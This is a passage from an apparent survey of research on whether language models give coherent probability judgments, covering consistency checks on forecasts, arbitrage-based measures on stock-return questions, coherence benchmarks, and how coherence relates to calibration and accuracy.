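This sum adds two probabilities and subtracts one, so the theory predicts an average of d instead of 0. A sum with as many additions as subtractions should average 0, and one with two more additions than subtractions should average 2d. All four models showed this pattern, as people do. The models' repeated answers also varied most near 0.5, as the theory predicts. The larger model in each family was less incoherent.

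The pattern of sums is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge, answering 0.5 to every question would also produce it. Their results also could not distinguish the Bayesian Sampler from Costello and Watts's noise theory, since both predict a pull toward 0.5. They favored the Bayesian Sampler because predicting the next word resembles Bayesian inference under certain assumptions, though they note that one of these assumptions may not strictly hold for the words of a text.

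With d = 0.14, the formula also correctly predicts Jev's average partition sum of 1.14, its average of 0.38 for single labels and its average of 0.62 for "either of the other two". But it predicts 0.62 for "not X" as well, where Jev averaged 0.67. It also allows no average answer below 0.14 or above 0.86, and some of Jev's are within 0.1 of 0 or 1. A single pull toward 0.5, equally strong for every question, therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

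### A newer comparison with people

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) found that GPT-5's probability judgments were far more coherent than people's. The human answers came from 553 Americans who, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, each judged 78 probabilities about whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states. GPT-5 answered the same questions 553 times, each time playing a person with one participant's age, gender, education and home state.

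| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap from 1, Trump or Biden wins a state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average gap from 1, four combined results for two states | 1.250 | 0.00108 |
| "A and B" more probable than A or than B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A or B" less probable than A or than B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

The human gap of 0.248 does not contradict support theory, which concerns the average total rather than the gap in each pair. But the four combined results are harder to explain with the sampling theory. Someone who answered 0.5 to all four would miss by 1.0, but people missed by 1.25, so a pull toward 0.5 is unlikely to be the only cause.

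GPT-5's almost perfect results on negation pairs may be partly due to the test's design. The model could see its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single states came first. So when it judged Trump's chance in Ohio after Biden's, it could subtract its earlier answer from 1. Imannezhad and colleagues chose the seven-answer limit to imitate human memory, and they acknowledge that visible answers might help a model stay consistent.

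Even with this help, GPT-5 broke the rules for "and" and "or" in almost a fifth of cases. People often gave "A and B" a higher probability than both of its parts. GPT-5 rarely did this, but it sometimes gave the combination a higher probability than the less probable part. As with Jev, giving a statement and its negation probabilities that added up to 1 did not guarantee coherence elsewhere.

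## What tests on forecasts have found

Language models also give incoherent probabilities for events that have not happened yet, whose outcomes they cannot have memorized. Researchers have tested this since 2023, first with lists of separate logical checks and more recently with the complete test described earlier. In the largest of these tests, the least coherent model was about 100 times as incoherent as the most coherent one.

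### The first consistency checks

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) presents a way to find mistakes in models whose answers no human can verify. When two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. The paper applies this idea to chess engines, to legal judgments, and to forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

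The forecasting test had 380 items and four checks:

- **Negation.** They paired 175 questions with their negations. One asked whether women will hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035.
- **Paraphrase.** They asked 104 questions in four wordings each.
- **One-way quantities.** They asked for 50 quantities at five dates from 2025 to 2040. Each could move in only one direction. For example, the men's 100-meter world record cannot get slower.
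- **Bayes' rule.** For 51 pairs of events, the probability of A given B times the probability of B must equal the probability of B given A times the probability of A.

Fluri and colleagues scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. For a negation pair, a violation is strong if the two probabilities add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2.

| Strong violations | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
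|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-way quantities | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on every check except Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks may keep exposing errors even as models improve. But their score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just over 0.04 counts as a strong violation, while a negation pair has to be off by five times as much. The 58.8% and 10.9% figures are therefore not comparable. GPT-4's small improvement on Bayes' rule is still informative, because both models were scored on the same scale.

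Chance explains only a small part of these results. The researchers took the median of several answers to each question. They also repeated the paraphrase test by asking the same question four times instead of wording it four ways, and estimated that randomness caused less than a fifth of the strong violations.

Paleka and colleagues replaced these separate scales with a single one, the guaranteed improvement in the log score, and increased the number of checks to ten. They took questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles. All were about events after the models' training data ended. They used a language model to combine the questions into groups with known logical relations, and a further model call to reject groups that did not fit those relations. Each check had 500 groups, 200 from the websites and 300 from the news.

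The detailed results are for o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. A check again fails if the violation is at least about as bad as giving a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation.

| Requirement | Failures, website questions | Failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 18% |
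| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24% | 23% |
| P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 48% | 48% |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% | 63% |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| The same rule for three events | 30% | 54% |
| P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | 47% | 45% |

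The sixth row is closest to a partition sum because it divides "A or B" into two exclusive parts. The model failed this check about as often as it failed the one for negation pairs.

Requirements that only set limits should be easier to meet than equations, and o1-mini failed two of the three less often. The exception was "A or B", which it failed twice as often as "A and B", possibly because it gave low probabilities to every kind of combined question. If it gives 0.3 to A, 0.4 to B and 0.25 to both combinations, "A and B" passes because 0.25 is below both parts, but "A or B" fails because it should be at least 0.4.

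Other researchers have since reused the 3,000 checks on events up to 2028. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 52,000 forecasting questions made from news articles. Training reduced the model's average violation from 0.031 to 0.026, or by 15%. (The main text gives 44%, but the results for the ten checks support the smaller figure.) The violation for "A and B" fell by 75%, but the violation for negation pairs, the simplest check, rose from 0.043 to 0.063. That rise is roughly the difference between giving a statement and its negation 0.60 each and giving them 0.62 each.

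### Fourteen questions about one return

Andrews and Sarkar asked about stock returns, where the logical relations between questions follow from arithmetic, so they did not need a language model to write related ones. They gave the model a stock's returns on the previous 60 trading days, divided by their standard deviation, but not the company's name. The next day's return, on the same scale, must fall into one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or 1 and above.

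These four ranges form a partition, which gives 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain: four single ranges, six pairs and four sets of three. The model gives a probability for each event in a separate session. Andrews and Sarkar did this for 100 stock-days, drawing two stocks at random on each of 50 dates between August and December 2025.

They tested 15 models but did most of their work with GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI released it ten days before the first possible date, so its training data could not have included the returns. Some of the other models might have been trained on the returns, which could make their forecasts look too accurate. But it would not make the forecasts look incoherent, since a model that had memorized the return could answer 0 or 1 to every question and still be consistent.

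GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average arbitrage profit of the 15 models, at 0.0021. Its profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.005 on 15, and at least 0.01 on only six. Rounding cannot explain profits this large. The earlier example, in which two ranges had probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 separately but 0.8167 together, comes from this test and was unusually incoherent, with a profit of 0.0111.

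Mistral Small 3.2, from the French company Mistral, had the highest average profit, 0.199. The two extremes are easier to compare in other terms:

| | GPT-OSS-120B | Mistral Small 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average arbitrage profit | 0.0021 | 0.199 |
| Guaranteed profit on a total stake of $100 | $0.21 | $19.94 |
| Largest change to any answer needed for coherence | 0.2 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
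| Total of a negation pair that would give the same profit | 1.004 | 1.4 |

GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions on this task are too small to matter for most purposes, but Mistral's are large enough to matter. A user who needs the probability of a large loss might decide differently if the answer moved by 20 points.

The other 13 models included versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.6, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. In 101 of the 105 pairs of models, the average profits differed by too much to be due to the choice of dates and stocks. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate. However, all the models except GPT-OSS-120B answered each question only once, so their profits include an unknown amount of random variation.

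### Questions that link stocks or days

Andrews and Sarkar next showed GPT-OSS-120B the past returns of two stocks, A and B. They asked the usual 14 questions about each stock and 16 more about combinations, such as the probability that A falls below −1 and B rises above 1 on the same day. Even on the 14 questions about a single stock, the model's answers were less coherent than when it saw only that stock. Adding the 16 combinations raised the average profit by another 0.0024, which is more than the average profit for this model in the original test.

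Questions linking returns on different days also raised the profit. The size of this effect is harder to interpret because the prompt changes with the number of days. The model's answers about the next day were more coherent when the prompt mentioned three days than when it mentioned two, even though the questions were the same, so only comparisons between questions with the same introduction are reliable.

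The control with eight events, described earlier, rules out the possibility that the 16 extra questions raised the profit only by giving the bettor more bets to choose from. In the control's linked version, the probabilities of four combinations must add up to the probability of a single range. This version had a higher average profit than the other version, by 0.0010 for two stocks and by 0.0021 in a similar comparison for two days.

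Across all the sets of events that Andrews and Sarkar built, the two versions use the same combinations, grouped differently. The model's answers contain the same errors in both, but the extra equation makes some of them visible, so the model does not necessarily find linked questions harder.

### Headlines, coffee and gut feelings

The same model's coherence also depended on what else was in the prompt. In further experiments, Andrews and Sarkar asked the original 14 questions but changed one part of the prompt at a time.

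Giving the model a count of how many of the past 60 returns fell into each range made its answers more coherent. Telling it instead to count the returns itself, use the proportions as a starting point and then apply its judgment made the answers much less coherent. The researchers did not test why. Perhaps the model counted or adjusted differently in each of the 14 sessions, whereas the ready-made count gave every session the same starting point.

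Naming the company raised the profit slightly, and adding a recent news headline about it raised the profit a lot. A headline could properly change a forecast, but the model saw the same headline with all 14 questions, so a coherent forecaster would have adjusted all 14 answers consistently.

Finally, Andrews and Sarkar added a short remark from the person asking. They tried seven remarks, and at least six made the answers significantly less coherent. Some were irrelevant, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or that the person's phone battery was at 70%. Others expressed fear about the stock or mentioned that the person had invested 10% of their savings in the company. The two remarks with the largest effects were one saying that the person felt optimistic and one admitting that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. At worst,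 irrelevant remarks made the average profit about ten times as high.

A small pull toward the number in the remark would be enough to produce an effect of this size. Suppose the model would otherwise give 0.30 to an event and 0.70 to its negation, and both questions include the gut feeling of 70%. If each answer moves a tenth of the way toward 0.70, the first becomes 0.34 and the second stays at 0.70. The total is then 1.04 and the arbitrage profit is 0.02, about ten times the model's usual average. Such a pull cannot explain the effect of the coffee, which involves no number.

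Real conversations could produce larger contradictions than this experiment did. Andrews and Sarkar attached the same remark to all 14 questions, but real users' remarks vary. An optimistic remark from one user and an anxious one from another might shift the model's answers to two related questions in opposite directions.

### Returns up to ten years ahead

Andrews and Sarkar also asked the model about the stock's return on a single trading day two, five or ten years later, and told it to assume that the stock would still be trading. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, between three and four times the average for the next day.

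The differences between the three horizons are well within the margin of error, so the model did not become less coherent as the date moved from two years to ten. The increase over next-day forecasts may be due to the more complicated prompt rather than the distance of the date. The long-range prompt has to specify which day it means and what to assume about the company's survival, and this model was sensitive to much smaller changes in wording.

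These results come from a single, unusually orderly domain. A model can estimate the probability of each range by counting past returns, but it has no comparable method for the outcome of an election or a war. The experiments on linked questions, prompts and distant dates also used only one model, which Andrews and Sarkar chose because early trials on other data suggested it was particularly coherent. A remark about a phone battery might have more or less effect on a model whose answers are already far apart. The ranking of the 15 models might also change under a different prompt.

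### Prediction markets with several outcomes

Prediction markets, where people trade bets on future events, are a natural source of partitions because many of their questions have several exclusive outcomes. But most studies that use them do not test whether probabilities given separately add up to 1. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, collected 1,367 events with 72,136 possible outcomes in total. The model sees the current market prices and then gives a probability for every outcome of an event, so it can compare the outcomes and can copy prices that already add up to about 1. Not all of these events are partitions. For example, one is about which people President Trump will officially meet in 2025, and he could meet several of them.

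*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) also uses a prompt that lists all the outcomes and asks for a probability for each. The prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026) does the same and tells the model to make the probabilities add up to 1. This is sensible for getting a good forecast, but it does not test whether the probabilities would be coherent if the model were asked about each outcome separately.

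Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, came closer to testing separate answers, using 67 events from the prediction market Polymarket with up to eight exclusive outcomes each. Because the study is about systems that divide a task among several models, Kotawala assigned each outcome at random to one of four: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B. The resulting incoherence may therefore come from incoherence within each model or from disagreement between models.

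To separate the two, Kotawala also replaced each model's answers with the nearest coherent set before combining them. On partitions, this reduced the average distance from coherence from 0.312 to 0.098, so most of the original incoherence came from within the models. This is the straight-line distance used in the geometric proof, and the two figures correspond to partition sums at most about 0.62 and 0.19 away from 1. On negation pairs from the checks by Paleka and colleagues, the same replacement reduced the distance only from 0.144 to 0.114. This fits the pattern in the previous section, where totals were often closer to 1 for two alternatives than for three or more.

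Kotawala's other results mostly measure disagreement between models. After each model's answers were repaired, the average distance between models over all the Polymarket partitions was 0.118. It was 0.072 for a stronger group made up of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. These distances don't measure how coherent each model was before the repair.

The most extreme totals came from 100 further partitions in which each model saw only its own question and the answers were left uncorrected. One partition covered the type of company that would have the largest US stock market debut by an AI startup in 2026. The four models gave probabilities of 0.39 to infrastructure, 0.73 to model developers, 0.67 to applications and 0.71 to anything else, for a total of 2.50. In another partition, the probabilities for four options for the year of the next UK general election added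 up to 2.01. All 100 partitions were incoherent, and the eight worst had totals between 1.87 and 2.50.

Each set of answers came from more than one model, so some of the excess over 1 may be due to disagreement between models. But if every model were coherent, the total would average exactly 1 across all the ways of assigning the questions to models, because a model's high answer to one question would be balanced by its lower answers to the others. Totals around 2 therefore suggest that at least some of the models gave too much probability to the outcome they were asked about.

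## Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Coherence tests compare a model's answers only with each other, but they could still bear on accuracy in three ways. An incoherent set of answers must contain a mistake, which follows from logic alone. The other two possibilities need evidence. More coherent models may also be more accurate, and a single model may be wrong most often on the questions where it contradicts itself.

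### What incoherence proves

Suppose each event has a correct probability, such as the one the available evidence supports. The correct probabilities all come from one distribution, so an incoherent set of answers must differ from them somewhere. The duality between profit and distance implies that at least one answer is off by at least the arbitrage profit. In the central bank example, at least one of the answers 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 is off by at least 0.067, whatever the correct probabilities are. For Mistral Small 3.2's stock forecasts, this minimum error averaged about 20 percentage points.

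This figure is only a minimum, and it does not show which answer is wrong. If a model gives 0.7 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation, the correct probabilities could be 0.7 and 0.3, or 0.5 and 0.5. They could also be 0.1 and 0.9, in which case both answers are badly wrong.

A coherent set of answers has a minimum error of zero, but its actual error could be any size. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% passes every test of coherence, as does one who ignores the evidence and spreads probability evenly over the possible outcomes.

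### A high score for a model that knows nothing

Feng's JevBench is a coherence benchmark for typed-decision models, with 240 invented cases from 12 fields, such as customer support and legal contracts. Each case is a short text with 8 to 12 questions about it. A test changes a question, for example by rewording or negating it, and the model passes if its new probabilities are within 0.05 of the values its other answers imply. Feng sorts the benchmark's 50 coherence rules into five groups and averages the group scores.

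For comparison, he includes a reference model that ignores the text and gives every permitted answer the same probability:

| Group of rules | Average of 21 real models | Model that ignores the text |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording or relabelling changes nothing | 74.0 | 100 |
| Other questions in the same request change nothing | 97.1 | 100 |
| Probabilities add up across events | 36.8 | 47.1 |
| A narrower event is no more probable than a wider one | 75.1 | 100 |
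| Changing the list of options keeps the ratios between the rest | 75.5 | 100 |

The reference model scores 89.4 overall, the average of its five group scores. The best real model, Open-Jev-9B, scores 83.9. But the reference model answers only 39.8% of questions correctly, the same as guessing, while Open-Jev-9B answers 88.4% correctly.

The reference model does so well because it splits probability equally among the possible answers. It gives each of four options a probability of 1/4 however the question is worded. It gives 0.5 to both "A and B" and A, which breaks no rule, and 0.5 to both a statement and its negation, which add up to 1. It fails only when the correct answer depends on how much an option covers. If two of the four options are merged, the new option should get 1/2, but the model gives each of the three resulting options 1/3. It also gives a probability of 0.5 for "Is it option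 A?", although it gave option A only 1/4 in the multiple-choice question.

The rules about adding up are therefore the hardest to pass with uninformative answers, and seven of the 21 real models beat the reference model on them. Partition sums are likewise harder to pass this way than negation pairs. A model that answers 0.5 to every yes/no question passes on all negation pairs, but its total for three outcomes is 1.5 instead of 1. If the question lists the outcomes, though, a model could still pass by counting them and answering 1/3 each time.

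Language models often break these rules. When Feng negated a question by putting a fixed phrase in front of it, asking whether "yes" would be a false answer, the probabilities for the question and its negation added up to about 1 in only 7% of tests. With more natural negations, they did so in 42%.

A developer could also raise a model's coherence score by increasing its temperature, a setting that flattens its probabilities toward an even spread. The most probable answer doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same while the coherence score approaches 89.4. The Brier score, however, gets worse once the probabilities are flatter than the evidence warrants, so Feng recommends reporting coherence alongside accuracy and the Brier score.

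### Are more coherent models more accurate?

Among Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the more coherent ones were more accurate. The rank correlation between average arbitrage profit and average Brier score was 0.91. A value of 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both measures, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.1966 to 0.2157, and only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed by more than chance would explain. Accuracy varied little because a stock's next-day return is very hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve with the same spread as over the previous 60 days, a forecaster who knew only this would expect a score of about 0.205. Since no model can do much better, the models differ mainly in how badly they misjudge the frequencies this curve implies,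 and incoherent answers are bound to misjudge them. The correlation between coherence and accuracy may be weaker on questions that depend on knowing particular facts.

Part of the correlation also follows from the dominance theorem. Moving a model's 14 answers to the nearest coherent set lowers its average Brier penalty by at least the square of the arbitrage profit divided by 14. For Mistral Small 3.2, the reduction is at least 0.0028, about 15% of the distance between the best and worst scores. Memory may have added to the correlation too, since a model that remembered the returns from its training would be both accurate and coherent.

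The other possibility is that a generally more capable model is better at everything, including accuracy and coherence. Andrews and Sarkar do not adjust for this, and JevBench gives some reason to take it seriously. Across its 21 models, coherence has a rank correlation of 0.64 with accuracy and −0.69 with the Brier score (negative because a lower Brier score is better). But Feng notes that the link with accuracy comes mostly from differences between kinds of model. Fourteen of the 21 are decoders, the design behind ordinary language models, and they answer 82% to 89% of questions correctly. Six of the other seven answer only 56% to 72% correctly, and most of them are also less coherent.

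Among the 14 decoders alone, Feng's published scores give a rank correlation of only about 0.27 between coherence and accuracy, and about −0.48 between coherence and the Brier score. With so few models, neither figure is clearly different from zero. OneJev-4B is the most accurate of all 21 models but ranks only tenth in coherence.

Paleka and colleagues compared coherence with the Brier score for forecasters built from eight models released in 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They left out forecasters that scored worse than someone who always answers 0.5. In this table, a positive number means that the more coherent forecasters were more accurate. "Log" is the guaranteed improvement in the log score, and "noise" is the measure that allows for the variation of a forecaster who runs a limited number of simulations:

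| Check | Website questions, log | Website questions, noise | News questions, log | News questions, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The checks differ greatly in how well they predict accuracy. Checks on conditional probabilities predicted it best. Negation pairs, the simplest check, predicted it well on the website questions, but on the news questions, greater coherence on them went with slightly lower accuracy. A single kind of check is therefore a poor substitute for a Brier score.

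Paleka and colleagues also measured general ability, using the models' error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. These error rates had a correlation of 0.55 with the Brier score on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The correlations for coherence under the log measure were higher, at 0.62 and 0.49. In these data, some of the link between coherence and accuracy would therefore remain after adjusting for MMLU, even if coherence and MMLU results were closely correlated. But the differences are small, the number of forecasters is limited, and one exam is a rough measure of ability.

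Making a model more coherent does not necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to agree better with its answers to related questions, and found no reliable gain in accuracy. This is compatible with the dominance theorem, which guarantees a better total score over the set of related questions, though the score on the one question that matters to the user can still get worse.

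### Calibration can improve without coherence

A calibrated model can be incoherent, as the earlier weather forecasts showed. Another example is a model that is right 60% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.6 in every answer. If it gives three different answers to one question on different runs, its confidences in them add up to 1.8.

Matta and colleagues built CoherenceBench, a set of tests that measures coherence and calibration separately. In their summary, they claim that common ways of reducing calibration error leave violations of the probability rules unchanged, and that calibration is therefore "orthogonal to probabilistic validity", but their detailed results are more mixed.

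In the main experiment, Matta and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model answer each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times. They grouped answers with the same meaning and added up the model's confidence in each group. The totals differed from 1 by an average of 5.1 with verbalized probabilities and 4.1 with token probabilities. A total below 1 can be off by at most 1, so most of the error must come from totals far above 1, with the model close to certain of nearly every answer it was shown.

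The same near-certainty made the model look coherent on another test. Some questions need two steps, such as identifying a film's director and then that person's birthplace. Confidence in the final answer should equal confidence in the first step multiplied by confidence in the second, given the first. With verbalized probabilities, the average gap between the two sides was only 0.06, because the model gave probabilities close to 1 for each step and for the final answer.

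When Matta and colleagues instead estimated confidence by counting how often each answer appeared, the gap was 0.26. After being told the correct answer to the first step, the model was less confident about the second step than about the whole question in 31% of cases. Matta and colleagues count this as incoherent because the second step alone is easier.

A coherent model can fail both tests. Suppose it assigns 90% probability to a film having been directed by a particular person born in Paris. If the question then names the real director, about whom the model has little information, its confidence in a birthplace should fall. The same mistake also produces a gap in the multiplication test, because the model has low confidence in the correct director but high confidence in its final answer. Both tests therefore partly measure accuracy. Estimating each confidence from only 16 answers also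 adds some random error.

Smaller experiments tested ways of improving calibration. Telling Llama 3 8B to think step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its gap on two-step questions from 0.244 to 0.144. Further training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on human feedback reduced its calibration error from 0.365 to 0.325 but made the gap about 15% larger. The published margins of error imply only about 40 usable two-step questions for this model, which is probably too few to distinguish a 15% change from chance.

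These results support the conclusion that better calibration does not guarantee better coherence. They don't support the claim that coherence stays unchanged, since the gap fell by 41% in one experiment. In the 70-billion-parameter model, calibration improved, but after the training the confidence scores no longer distinguished correct answers from wrong ones better than chance.

### When the direct answer and its parts disagree

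Potash tested whether a model's answers are less reliable when it contradicts itself. The idea came from Scientist AI, a system proposed by the research organization LawZero. Scientist AI would estimate probabilities partly by averaging over possible hidden explanations, which only works if the model's direct answer matches the average.

The hidden explanations form a partition, like the careful and careless newspaper in the earlier factory example. With K possible causes z₁, …, z_K of an event X, the law of total probability requires

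P(X) = P(z₁) × P(X given z₁) + … + P(z_K) × P(X given z_K).

The left side is the model's direct answer, and the right side is the answer implied by its other judgments, each given in a separate session. Potash uses three kinds of items. In the first, the hidden cause is the reliability of a source, and in the second, it is which of three faults a machine has. The third uses claims made up of several linked statements, with invented names so that the model cannot rely on memory. Some items give all the relevant rates as numbers, while others use words such as "usually". Potash generated the items from known probabilities, so he could measure accuracy separately from coherence.

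He tested seven models on 130 such comparisons each. The errors in the last two columns are in log-odds. If the correct probability is 50%, an error of 0.25 means an answer of about 56% or 44%, and an error of 1.68 means about 84% or 16%.

| Model | Average gap between direct and implied answers (percentage points) | Rank correlation between gap and error | Average error when the gap is small | Average error when the gap is large (cases) |
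|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 (2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 (4) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.1 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 (16) |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 (20) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 (25) |
| GLM 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 (32) |

Here, a small gap is at most 0.1 in log-odds, and a large gap is above 0.5. In every model, direct answers with large gaps had average errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those with small gaps. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, those averages are based on only two and four cases, respectively.

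Part of this relation is mechanical, as Potash points out. If a is the direct answer, d the implied answer and t the correct one, all in log-odds, then

|a − d| ≤ |a − t| + |d − t|.

When two answers are far apart, at least one of them must have a large error. This alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.37 between the gap and the error in the direct answer, if the errors in the two answers were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, and no question were harder than another. Mistakes that affect both answers equally would lower this figure, because they cancel out in the gap. This effect could therefore explain much of Potash's correlations of 0.40 to 0.62, but probably not all of it.

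Differences between items probably explain some of the rest. Averaged over the models, the error in the direct answer was 0.09 on items that gave all their rates as numbers and 0.69 on items that used words. Gaps were also larger on the items with words, so a user could get some of the same warning by noticing that a question is vague.

Even if the relation is only mechanical, the gap can help someone choose which answers to check before the correct ones are known. But it doesn't show whether the direct answer or the implied one is more trustworthy, and this varied between models. When the gap was large, Gemini's implied answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases, while Claude Haiku's was closer in only 28%. Across all comparisons, the implied answer was closer in 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, so replacing every direct answer with the implied one would usually not help.

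Checking the partition sum alone would have missed most of these contradictions. Each model's probabilities for the hidden causes typically summed to within 0.02 of 1, and rescaling them to sum to exactly 1 reduced the average gap by at most about a quarter. The models could divide probability among the causes but did not always combine it correctly with their other probabilities.

Longer reasoning did not prevent incoherence. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the most coherent models, used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. When rewording a question led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more coherent.

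### High totals as a sign of ignorance

The question in Potash's test includes the causes, but for ordinary factual questions a tester first has to find the competing answers. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) have the model generate the competing answers. Their method, DINCO, is based on the idea that a model that has little information about a subject is easily swayed by whatever the prompt suggests. A model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the statement that he was born in 1980 and, in another session, 60% to the statement that he was born in 1990.

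The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question and generates several rival answers that it considers likely.
2. In separate prompts, it rates its confidence in each answer.
3. A smaller model checks whether the rivals really contradict the original answer and whether any of them repeat each other. Rivals that fail these checks count for less.
4. The confidence in the original answer is divided by the total for all the answers, if that total is above 1.

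In the example, the probabilities for the two birth years add up to 1.2, so the confidence in 1980 falls from 0.6 to 0.5. If the model also gave 0.6 to each of two other years, the total would be 2.4 and the confidence would fall to 0.25. Totals below 1 stay as they are, because the list may not include the correct answer.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin first checked whether high totals go with wrong answers. They gave Qwen3-8B 1,000 trivia questions. If its probabilities reflected gaps in its knowledge, the totals should have been near 1 for questions it got right and near 0 for those it got wrong. Many wrong answers did have totals near 0, but enough others had very high totals that both the mean and the median were higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

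They then tested whether dividing by the total gives better confidence estimates. The full DINCO method also averages the result with the share of repeated answers that match the original. In this table, calibration error is better when lower. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance:

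| Model | Calibration error: original, divided, full DINCO | Discrimination: original, divided, full DINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240, 0.171, 0.097 | 0.817, 0.853, 0.879 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387, 0.084, 0.177 | 0.720, 0.806, 0.835 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189, 0.168, 0.044 | 0.826, 0.845, 0.864 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.300, 0.218, 0.121 | 0.702, 0.791, 0.817 |

The improvement in discrimination is the best evidence that the totals contain information about accuracy. If a model were overconfident by the same factor on every question, dividing by that factor would improve its calibration but leave the order of its answers unchanged. Dividing by each question's own total changed the order and placed more of the correct answers above the wrong ones. Discrimination also rose for GPT-4.1 on a harder set of factual questions, from 0.644 to 0.729.

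Asking about all the answers in one prompt works less well. In all four models, discrimination on the trivia questions was lower when the model listed its best guesses with a probability for each than when it rated answers separately. Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that a model can use simple arithmetic to make the numbers in one prompt add up, which hides the contradictions that their method uses.

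The results don't prove that suggestibility is the cause. Wang and Stengel-Eskin assume that it inflates the probabilities of all competing answers to a question by the same factor, in which case dividing by the total recovers the model's underlying probabilities. But dividing could also help if a high total only meant that a question had many plausible answers, since such questions are harder to get right.

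The method also requires the answers to be mutually exclusive. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin left out the check for overlap, Qwen3-8B's calibration error after division rose from 0.171 to 0.358, which is worse than the 0.240 before any correction. Without the check, different wordings of the same answer are treated as competing answers, so a model that rightly gives each a high probability appears incoherent.

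## Whether a next-word predictor can have coherent probabilities

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that even better models will keep giving incoherent probabilities, because any system that answers by predicting the next word will contradict itself when it answers related questions in separate sessions. Dragonevskiy has a different argument, which starts from disagreement among the people who wrote the training text. Both arguments bear on whether a model's probabilities express beliefs at all.

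### Goldstein's argument

Goldstein relies on four premises:

1. The system chooses an answer by how probable it is as text. It either always takes the most probable answer, which is called greedy selection, or draws one at random according to the probabilities.
2. The next-token probabilities respect the meaning of the questions. For example, "yes" to "Is A true?" is as probable as "no" to "Is A not true?". Goldstein calls this semantic coherence.
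3. When asked how likely an event is, the model divides its next-token probability among several numbers. It treats several hypotheses about the probabilities as possible, and none of them has half the weight.
4. For some events, the less probable hypotheses agree with each other but not with the most probable one.

In his example, events A and B cannot both occur, and the model gives weight to three hypotheses:

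| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

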